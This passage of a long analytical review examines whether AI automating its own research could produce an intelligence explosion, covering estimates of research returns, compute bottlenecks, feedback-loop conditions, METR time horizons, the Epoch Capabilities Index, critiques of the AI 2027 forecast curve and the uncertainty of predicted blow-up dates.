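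Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for the three subfields and got λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress reaches ten times today's pace after about 17 months. They add that this requires full automation, no other bottlenecks, and *r* staying at its historical level.

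A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ were 1 and *r* stayed at 1.39, β would be 0.72, and the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17.

The most basic weakness of these estimates is their measure of effort. Ho and Whitfill count the people who published papers in a subfield. This leaves out researchers in neighbouring fields whose ideas helped, and counts a student and a leading engineer equally. Defining a subfield more widely might have made measured effort grow faster or more slowly, which would have changed *r*.

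Computing power grew rapidly over the same years, which is harder to correct for. The transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, brings large gains when trained with a lot of computing power and only small gains otherwise. Some of the apparent improvement in software may therefore come from increased computing power. An intelligence explosion driven by software alone would have to continue on roughly fixed hardware, so this bias makes the historical *r* too high for forecasting one.

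Estimates of progress also vary. Cunningham and colleagues collect several for how much less computing it takes each year to train a model to a given level. One is a threefold gain a year in pretraining. Another is 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest, and a third, which covers every stage of development, is tenfold. If research effort triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, those rates imply values of *r* from 0.37 to 2.1.

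Other biases make the estimates too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, including better tools and scaffolds. They also usually measure how much compute it takes to train a model, while the number of AI researchers that a company can run depends on how much compute it takes to run each one. Nobody knows whether *r* is the same for training and running.

### More researchers or better ones

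If effort rises in proportion to *A*, many poor researchers are equal to a few excellent ones, and enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible and divides software progress into efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing can do on the tasks AI has already taken over. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

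For progress to accelerate without limit, AI's efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks left to people still slow research down. If only capability improves, AI takes on more and more tasks, but a fixed supply of AI labour has to cover them all. Tadepalli derives one version of *r* for efficiency and another for capability, and both must be above 1. Research never has to be fully automated, provided the human share shrinks quickly enough.

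Tadepalli estimates efficiency mainly from the falling amount of computing that models need to reach a fixed score on a science test. Combined with three other estimates, this gives efficiency growth of about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, so *r* is 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. If research tasks vary in length as METR's 96 test tasks do, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that people still do. Tadepalli attributes about 46% of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to computing. These estimates give an *r* of 3.45 for capability, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

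Tadepalli then drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and progress accelerated without limit in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns that the 49% isn't a probability, because the input ranges only span the published evidence. The draws are more useful for showing that efficiency progress is worth measuring. Progress accelerated without limit in 85% of the draws in the fifth with the fastest efficiency progress, and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

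The capability estimate is probably the weaker of the two. It assumes that a model can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. A model that can do eight hours of a programmer's work may still be poor at choosing which experiment to run, even if that choice takes an experienced researcher ten minutes. The calculation also leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments.

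### Does research run out of computing power?

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and that a day's work by one researcher takes about 500,000. If AI could do expert-level research at today's running costs, OpenAI could therefore do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while the leading companies employ thousands. But researchers also need computers to test their ideas, and the number of experiments wouldn't rise with the number of researchers.

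Whether this matters depends on how easily research labour can replace computing, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative prices of the two. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. In one specification, labour and computing are good substitutes, so a software explosion is possible. The other assumes that useful experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, and it finds that extra labour can hardly replace computing, which makes a software explosion impossible.

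A made-up example shows how the same budgets can support both results. Suppose that over some years the price of computing falls fivefold relative to wages, and a company ends up with a hundred times as much computing and ten times as many researchers. Computing per researcher has risen tenfold, more than the fivefold fall in price. This implies an elasticity of substitution of about 1.4, so the two inputs are substitutes.

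Suppose instead that researchers learn only from experiments near the size of the largest training runs, which have also grown a hundredfold. Each experiment needs a hundred times as much computing at a fifth of the price, so it costs twenty times as much. The company can run only as many experiments as before, which is a tenth as many per researcher. Experiments per researcher fall tenfold when their price rises twentyfold, so the elasticity is about 0.77 and the inputs are complements.

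We can't tell from the budgets alone which description is right, because that depends on whether small experiments predict what will work at large scale. Sometimes they do, and researchers already use scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to its size and training, to predict the results of large training runs from much smaller ones. More researchers might also get better at designing small experiments. But an idea that works on a small model can fail on a large one, and nobody has published enough data to show how often that happens.

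Forethought argues that better algorithms have reduced the compute each experiment needs and could keep speeding up both experiments and training runs. In Whitfill and Wu's second specification, this doesn't solve the problem, because the same algorithms also make the largest training runs more efficient. If useful experiments have to keep pace with those runs, they must become more demanding too.

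Software progress could speed up a lot even if computing power limits it. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* describes a case with an elasticity of about 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers makes software progress about 30 times as fast. At that pace, ten years of progress would take four months. The speed-up couldn't exceed that without more computing power, and progress would slow again as ideas got harder to find.

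In the comments on that post, its author accepts an argument that the true limit is even higher. If computing and labour were strong complements in AI research, one of them should have become a hard bottleneck as their ratio changed by several orders of magnitude, but neither has. The author thinks this argument is weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, and Whitfill and Wu's two specifications differ on whether it is.

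### A loop of elasticities

Cunningham and colleagues model the feedback as a causal loop, without having to specify exactly how AI systems, people and experiments combine. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which adds to research effort, which produces better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity. The loop accelerates by itself if a 1% improvement at one point leads, after a full pass around the loop, to a further improvement of more than 1%.

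The condition is

*r* × (effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from better algorithms) > 1

where each bracket is an elasticity and *r* is again the return to research effort. A strong link can make up for a weak one, but a link with an elasticity near zero stops the loop however strong the others are. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a self-sustaining acceleration. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time, whereas Chan and colleagues use the term for AI progress that compresses years into months or less.

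AI could speed up its own development without becoming much more useful for other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help to produce everything else. AI systems can test in seconds whether a change makes code faster and learn from the result, so they might become superhuman at optimising code while improving slowly at running a business. A breakthrough in how models learn could still extend these gains to broader work.

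Even the narrow loop may produce only a temporary speedup. Any part of training that AI can't improve will limit overall progress, and other parts may have little room left to improve. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, better code can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where it can check results with little effort, so we could see fast early gains and still learn little from them about later ones.

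Revenue adds further loops, since a company with better AI can earn more and buy more computers. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Tom Davidson and colleagues give a general condition for when such a network of loops makes growth accelerate. They put the strength of every link between the growing quantities into a matrix, and growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, a measure of how strongly the whole network amplifies itself, is above 1. Several loops can therefore accelerate growth together even if each is too weak to do so alone. Cunningham and colleagues work out a version in which a software loop with a strength of 0.6 and revenue loops that add 0.5 would be enough. The revenue loops act more slowly, though, because buying chips and building data centres takes longer than changing software.

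### Fifteen per cent per point

Cunningham and colleagues quantify the software loop by measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each AI model estimated from many benchmarks. They set *r* at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. In past data, each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points to a model's score, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same.

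With *r* at 1, doubling algorithmic efficiency again requires doubling research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a gain of 4.5 points at least doubles research effort, or raises it by about 15% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make the company's research about 15% more productive to sustain the loop.

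The best available comparison covers a longer period. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had little measurable effect on engineers' productivity. In a more recent survey, Anthropic staff said that another model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching 15% per point would have required an almost twelvefold gain in research productivity.

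The 9% is probably too high for the period as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated the effect, and research also depends on computing, so making people four times as productive raises research productivity by less than that. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be about 4% per point.

But an average can hide a recent rise. If productivity had doubled over the first twelve points and again over the last four, the average would still be 9%, but each of the last four points would have added about 17%. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is increasing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. They conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but could soon become so.

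That conclusion depends heavily on *r*. If algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold, and nothing else changes, *r* is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, so the same 9% would be enough. The calibration can't rule out that the loop already sustains itself, though the more cautious figures for both efficiency and productivity suggest it doesn't.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe an indirect way to estimate the missing elasticity. If companies divide their research budgets efficiently, the elasticity equals the share of spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by a factor that converts an improvement in AI into an equivalent increase in its quantity. Older data put this factor between 0.15 and 0.3 per ECI point. At those values, AI labour would have to make up at least half of research spending to reach the 15% threshold. Computing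 for experiments takes a large share of the budget, so even a company with no human researchers might fall short. However, the factor comes from two studies of different tasks and models, and may be out of date.

### What the companies report

In 2026, AI companies began publishing measures of how much of their own research AI does. All the figures below come from the companies themselves, as cited by Chan and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues.

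| Company | Measure | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of approved code written by AI | Low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Share of research and development done by AI with only high-level human supervision | 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August 2026 |
| Anthropic | Lines of code merged per engineer per day | About eightfold increase from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 |
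| Anthropic | How often Claude made better research decisions than people | 50% for models from 2025, 64% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 |
| OpenAI | Share of research computing used to run coding AI | Hundredfold increase in six months, reported in July 2026 |

These changes are large, but none of them measures how fast AI itself is improving. Lines of code are a poor measure because AI can write a lot of code that adds little. The 26% is more informative. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic calculated it by dividing its model development into 378 kinds of task, weighting them by staff time and rating how far AI had taken over each one. But if that 26% of the work took no time at all and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The gain could be larger if staff moved to the remaining tasks.

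The hundredfold rise OpenAI reports must have started from a share of 1% or less. The figure measures an input, since computing that runs coding AI counts as research effort. If effort has risen sharply and efficiency progress hasn't, the value of *r* estimated from recent years will be lower than the older values.

AI also doesn't yet seem able to do all the work of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. They think productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion but are probably approaching it. They base this on Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, so it isn't independent support.

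AI companies could supply much better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much of these companies' research budgets is spent on running AI. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, then comparing their progress. Using AI labour instead of human labour would reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing, or both.

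## Fitting accelerating curves to AI capability data

AI companies publish little about the inputs to their research, but outsiders can test the resulting models. If AI is speeding up AI research, model capabilities should be improving faster than before. Most attempts to check this use METR's time horizon or the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both have risen faster since 2024 than before. It is much harder to say whether they will keep speeding up, because several kinds of curve fit a few years of noisy scores, and the curve's shape depends partly on the choice of scale.

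### From task lengths to a trend

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced this method. The January 2026 version has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt them, typically about four attempts per task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

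Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the successes and failures:

log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *a* − *b* log<sub>2</sub>*t*

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *a* measures the model's ability, and *b* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *p* is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2<sup>*a*/*b*</sup>.

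The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work, and models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes at the time. It always succeeded at a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people who were new to the project, so someone familiar with it would probably be faster.

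Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the pace might have picked up in 2024. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates for some leading models, from which one can work out the doubling times in between:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
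| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

The average doubling time is 4.7 months measured from GPT-4 and 3.4 months measured from o1, so a quoted doubling time is incomplete without a start date. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* (2026) estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing, presumably because that share can't keep rising as fast as it has.

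The estimate in the last row of the table is very uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and failed too few to estimate an upper limit well. Even if the GPT-5 figure were exact, the doubling time between the two models could be anywhere from six weeks to eight months. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

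Extending the old trend has also produced forecasts that were too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 came only weeks later. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) doesn't take that number literally but concludes that the forecast was much too conservative.

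Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Even so, METR added much longer tasks in its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

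### A straight line with a bend in it

The ECI needs no human timings. It combines scores from many benchmarks with item-response theory, the statistics that exam boards use to compare candidates who sat different papers. In its simplest form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*k*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *k* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores. GPT-4 and a model from 2026 may have no useful test in common, but models released between them have taken both the older tests and the newer ones, which puts everything on one scale. The drawback, as Nguyen and Fithian note, is that a point on this scale has no meaning outside it, whereas an hour of human work does.

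Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, almost twice as fast as before. Since September 2024 the rate has been about 14 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, which is about 16 points a year. So on this index, progress in publicly released models sped up once and then continued at a roughly steady rate for two years.

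Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three metrics but not on a fourth, WeirdML V2, where models had no access to external tools. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models arrived, so it could have missed a speed-up there. The other three metrics concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. The speed-up may be smaller in work that is harder to check.

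ECI and the 80% time horizon agree closely. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months. At half that rate, it would double every eight months, which is roughly the pace METR found before 2024. This agreement isn't independent confirmation, because the rule comes from the same models that METR tested.

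Signs of a second speed-up, at Anthropic, emerged in November 2026. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, quotes their finding that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI.

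This is the most direct evidence so far that the research loop is getting stronger, but outsiders can't check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The result also depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, but he thinks the internal models rule this out. Naam replies that part of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

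### Exponential, hyperbola or S-curve

METR fitted a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola to its time horizons for models released between early 2019 and March 2025. The exponential fitted much better than the other two, which counts against the claim that the data up to that point already curved toward a blow-up date. But the comparison stops just when the faster pace was becoming visible.

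The data since then fit at least two explanations. One is that companies learned to train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which moved progress from one exponential to a steeper one. The other is that the doubling time keeps shrinking. Suppose the horizon was 12 hours in February 2026 and the next doubling takes four months. If every later doubling also takes four months, the horizon is 96 hours a year later. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, it is about 125 hours. The top of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is more than twelve times the bottom, so a difference of 30% is too small to detect. The statistician Jonas Moss, whose work Nguyen and Fithian cite, argued in 2026 that METR's data can't distinguish between the possible trajectories.

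An S-shaped curve is just as hard to exclude, since its early part looks like an exponential. METR doesn't fit one because it has seen no sign of slowing, and without a slowdown in the data, small changes in the early points can greatly change the estimated ceiling. Scores on individual benchmarks follow S-curves because they can't exceed 100%, so a flattening score on an old test is weak evidence that AI progress is flattening.

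An exponential that became steeper around 2024 is the simplest description of the public data so far. A further bend since late 2025 is plausible, mainly because of Anthropic's internal scores. Neither the METR data nor the ECI favors a hyperbola over these two descriptions, so any argument for one has to rest on the mechanism behind the growth.

### How the scale changes the shape

Whether progress counts as exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. When chess ratings rise in a straight line, for example, the odds of winning that they represent rise exponentially. Ord points out that it isn't clear which description is better.

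Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability works like a thermometer, on which each extra degree means the same amount of extra heat. For some tasks, the step from 0% to 1% matters most, since an AI that occasionally made a great scientific discovery would be transformative even if it usually failed. For others, such as flying a passenger plane, only the last fraction of a percent makes a system usable. Lewis accepts that benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but argues that they can't show how much better, which every claim about acceleration depends on.

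Time horizons have a natural unit, but equal ratios of time don't always mean equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed METR's results for 26 AI models and estimated from the data how a task's difficulty rises with the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes and rose roughly steadily elsewhere. A model therefore needs much less improvement to get from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Leading models crossed most of this flat range in the period between GPT-4 and o1, so the horizon probably exaggerated progress in those years. The flat range can't explain the faster growth since then, all of which happened above 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons themselves have grown exponentially.

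Whether growth is "faster than exponential" depends on the scale, because taking logarithms turns an exponential into a straight line and a double exponential into an exponential. But if a quantity goes to infinity on a certain date, its logarithm does too, so a finite-time singularity in the odds would also appear in the ratings on the same date. It would disappear only on a scale with a maximum, such as a percentage.

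Ord thinks a measure of AI capability could have what physicists call a coordinate singularity, an infinity that comes only from the choice of coordinates. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild published a description of black holes in which the mathematics became infinite at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came only from the coordinates he had used. For an AI example, suppose a system makes errors at random, 0.1 per hour on average, and any error ruins the task. Its 50% horizon, the length of task it has an even chance of completing, is then 6.9 hours. If engineers lower the error rate by 0.01 every month, the horizon is 14 hours after five months and 69 hours after nine. After ten months it is infinite, but nothing impossible has happened, because the error rate has simply fallen in a straight line to zero.

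The time horizon is somewhat like the average time between failures, so an infinite horizon might mean only that a system had become perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in METR's suite. The system could still be bad at learning from experience or having original ideas, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computing. Under METR's formula, even an imperfect model could have an infinite horizon. A model that succeeded at 60% of tasks of every length would have an infinite 50% horizon and no 80% horizon. Ord also doubts that an infinite horizon could drive an intelligence explosion, because the horizon measures task length, not the speed of research.

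Outside the benchmark, the choice between 50% and 80% success thresholds can also greatly change the estimated doubling time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, covers the research tasks of its own staff. Between March and October, the share that AI agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Curves like METR's, fitted to these figures, give a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of five months. The same curves give an 80% horizon of 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, which would mean a doubling time of a year and a half.

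These curves are rough because each has only two points, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. Still, Naam gets similar levels from more detailed figures: 16 minutes at OpenAI, after a correction for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. He calculates that estimates based on the ECI and METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times too long for real work at these two companies. METR's tasks don't show the same split, since its 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

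### The AI 2027 curve

The best-known forecast that relied on a shrinking doubling time belongs to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. One part of their timelines model extended METR's trend until AI could do the work of the best programmers. It gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, the one after that 3.65, and so on. The whole infinite series adds up to

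4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

This is a hyperbola with an ε of about 0.15 in the earlier growth equation. The starting horizon doesn't appear in the sum, so the curve reaches infinity after 45 months whether AI can do one-hour tasks today or only one-second tasks. It has surprisingly little effect on nearer milestones either. The table shows the time needed to reach a horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work:

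| Horizon today | Each doubling 10% shorter | Every doubling 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 24 months | 33 months |
| 1 minute | 34 months | 60 months |
| 1 second | 39 months | 86 months |

Starting with an AI that is 3,600 times less capable by this measure delays the milestone by 15 months on the shrinking schedule and 53 months on the constant one. The forecast hardly depends on the current horizon, which is the quantity METR measures best. It depends mostly on the 10% reduction in each successive doubling time, which nobody has measured. With a 5% reduction, the doubling times add up to 90 months, and with 15%, they add up to 30 months.

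In June 2025 the pseudonymous physicist titotal made several of these points in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. He objected that AI 2027 gave little justification for this particular curve, that the curve reached infinity at a fixed date almost regardless of the evidence, and that it matched METR's earlier data poorly. Extended back six years to 2019, the curve gives a doubling time of almost 12 months, whereas METR's trend line for the whole period gives about seven.

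The authors accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model, but defended the shape of the curve as a judgement about the future. They argued that going from one-day to two-day tasks may require new skills, while someone who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one. They also argued that an AI that matched people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon by definition, so if such an AI is possible, the horizon must eventually outgrow any exponential.

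This argument is sound but limited. It makes the infinity a coordinate singularity, one that comes from the choice of measure. The horizon would become infinite on the day AI stopped falling behind people on long tasks, but that day could be ordinary by any other measure. The argument also doesn't establish when the doubling times start to shrink, or by how much. It is consistent with a 10% reduction that began in 2025 or one that began in 2035.

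Their later model, from December 2025, relates the horizon to computing and research effort instead of the date, and simulates more explicitly how AI speeds up research. It put full automation of coding several years later than the first model had, mainly because they now expected less help from AI before that point. They have since moved their forecast earlier again. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as saying in November that the intelligence explosion will apparently happen in 2027 "after all". Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* describes the project's latest update as a response to METR's report on Anthropic.

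Critics of the benchmark think such forecasts are poorly supported whatever curve they use. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects to METR's small and unrepresentative sample of people and to its artificial tasks, in which mistakes have little consequence and no one else is involved. He also quotes the AI Futures Project, which says it used the benchmark because it was the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. The benchmark could be the best available and still have these flaws. Naam reports that the fast version of the original scenario had AI completing tasks of several months by late 2026, more than a hundred times the length he finds in real research at 80% success.

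### A date from one series

A smaller example shows how a curve-fitting procedure can produce a date by itself. Pedersen (2026), in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, is half a joke, but it includes all the steps. It takes five series: scores on MMLU (a general-knowledge test for language models), the number of tokens a dollar buys, the time between major model releases, the share of code written by GitHub's Copilot assistant, and the number of AI papers about "emergent" behaviour. To each it fits

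*y* = *k*/(*t*<sub>s</sub> − *t*) + *c*

where *t*<sub>s</sub> is the blow-up date, and *k* and *c* adjust the height of the curve. Pedersen first looked for the single *t*<sub>s</sub> that made the total error over all five series smallest. There was none, because the fit kept improving as the date moved further away. A hyperbola with a very distant blow-up date is almost a straight line, and straight lines fitted best. Any date from this method would simply have been the last one the computer was told to try.

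To get the date, Pedersen then fits each series separately and counts it only if the fit is best at some finite *t*<sub>s</sub>. Four series fail this test. Only the count of papers passes, and it gives a Tuesday in 2034. The date therefore depends entirely on the paper count, and removing any of the other series would not change it. Pedersen says this openly and concludes that human excitement about AI is what is growing hyperbolically.

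Even that conclusion is too strong, because an exponential would also pass the test. Fitting this hyperbola to a quantity that grows exponentially at a rate *g* gives a best-fit blow-up date roughly 2/*g* years after the middle of the data. If the number of papers doubles every three and a half years, that is about ten years. The procedure never compares the hyperbola with an exponential, so it can detect that a series curves upward but not that it will reach infinity at a finite date.

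Whether a series can pass the test depends on its scale. Pedersen took the logarithm of tokens per dollar because one very cheap model would otherwise have dominated the fit. That is reasonable, but it turns an exponential into a straight line and so removes the curvature being tested for. The paper count kept its original scale. MMLU scores can't go to infinity because they are capped at 100%. After a reader noticed that three of the scores were wrong, Pedersen corrected them and reran the fit, which gave the same date to the millisecond.

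## How uncertain a blow-up date is and how early acceleration shows

A predicted blow-up date can be wrong for three reasons. Important discoveries may happen to come earlier or later than average, the forecaster may have the wrong exponent, or growth may not follow the equation at all. Better measurement can narrow down the exponent, but the timing of discoveries would still make the date uncertain even if everything had been measured. A margin of error calculated from the equation doesn't include the chance that the equation is wrong.

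### Luck in the timing of discoveries

The smooth growth equation gives a single date because it treats progress as a continuous flow. Li and colleagues replace the flow with separate discoveries that arrive at random. Each discovery multiplies capability by the same factor and shortens the expected wait for the next one, so the time to blow-up is a sum of ever shorter waits:

time to blow-up = *m*(*e*<sub>0</sub> + *qe*<sub>1</sub> + *q*<sup>2</sup>*e*<sub>2</sub> + …)

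Here *m* is the expected wait for the next discovery, and each discovery multiplies the expected wait by *q*, which is below 1. Each *e* is an independent random number that averages 1 but is often much smaller and occasionally much larger. The average time to blow-up is *m*/(1 − *q*).

With the illustrative values from earlier, an ε of 0.39 and a current doubling time of 4.5 months, the smooth version blows up after about 16.7 months. In the random version, the spread of dates depends on how large the discoveries are:

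| Each discovery multiplies capability by | Average time to blow-up | 90% range | Chance of blow-up within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 months | almost zero |
| 1.1 | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 months | 0.7% |
| 2 | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 months | 14% |
| 10 | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 months | 20% |

Good and bad luck largely cancel out over hundreds of small discoveries, but when there are only a few large ones, the date depends mostly on how long the first few take. Nobody knows which row is closest to AI research, because the size of a discovery in the model doesn't correspond directly to anything in the data. Real discoveries also differ in size, and Li and colleagues prove that this makes the date less predictable than it would be if discoveries were equal in size and the average time to blow-up were the same.

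As the date approaches, the forecast becomes more precise in months but not as a share of the time remaining. After each discovery, the remaining waits form the same series as before with every term multiplied by *q*, so the range of possible dates and the expected time remaining shrink by the same factor. If each discovery doubles capability, the remaining time averages 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. So when the expected doubling time has fallen to one month, the blow-up could still be two months away or seven. This uncertainty remains even if the forecaster knows ε exactly.

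### An exponent close to the threshold

Luck changes only the date of a blow-up in this model; whether one happens depends on whether *r* is above 1. Li and colleagues' illustrative distribution gives a 74% chance of that. If *r* is above 1, the median wait in the smooth version is 17.3 months, but there is a 15% chance that the wait exceeds five years and a 7% chance that it exceeds ten. By comparison, if *r* were known to be 1.39 and discoveries doubled capability, luck alone would produce a wait of over five years in only about one in 7,000 cases.

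The average wait is infinite. The smooth formula for the wait is 1/(ε*g*), so the wait doubles when ε halves, and ε can be arbitrarily close to zero. This makes the chance of a very long wait inversely proportional to its length, at about 7% for waits longer than a decade and 0.7% for waits longer than a century. Each tenfold range of waits is a tenth as likely as the range before it, but its waits are ten times as long, so every range adds about the same amount to the average and the total grows without limit.

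An infinite average is useless as a summary, because the average can be infinite even when the blow-up is probably not far away. A forecaster should report the median and some probabilities instead, and should say that the median of 17.3 months covers only the cases in which a blow-up happens. There is a 26% chance of no blow-up, so the chance of one within 17.3 months is 37%, not 50%.

### Fitted dates move as data come in

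A forecaster could try to estimate the exponent and the date together from the growth curve. Roodman's median date for world output moved from 2031 to 2047 when he added nineteen years of data. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, the source of Johansen and Sornette's historical fits, also reports large uncertainty in the date.

Much more evidence comes from stock markets, where the physicist Didier Sornette and his colleagues have fitted such curves for decades. On their curve, the price rises ever more steeply toward a critical time, when a crash is most likely. The price also swings around this trend, and the swings become faster as that time approaches.

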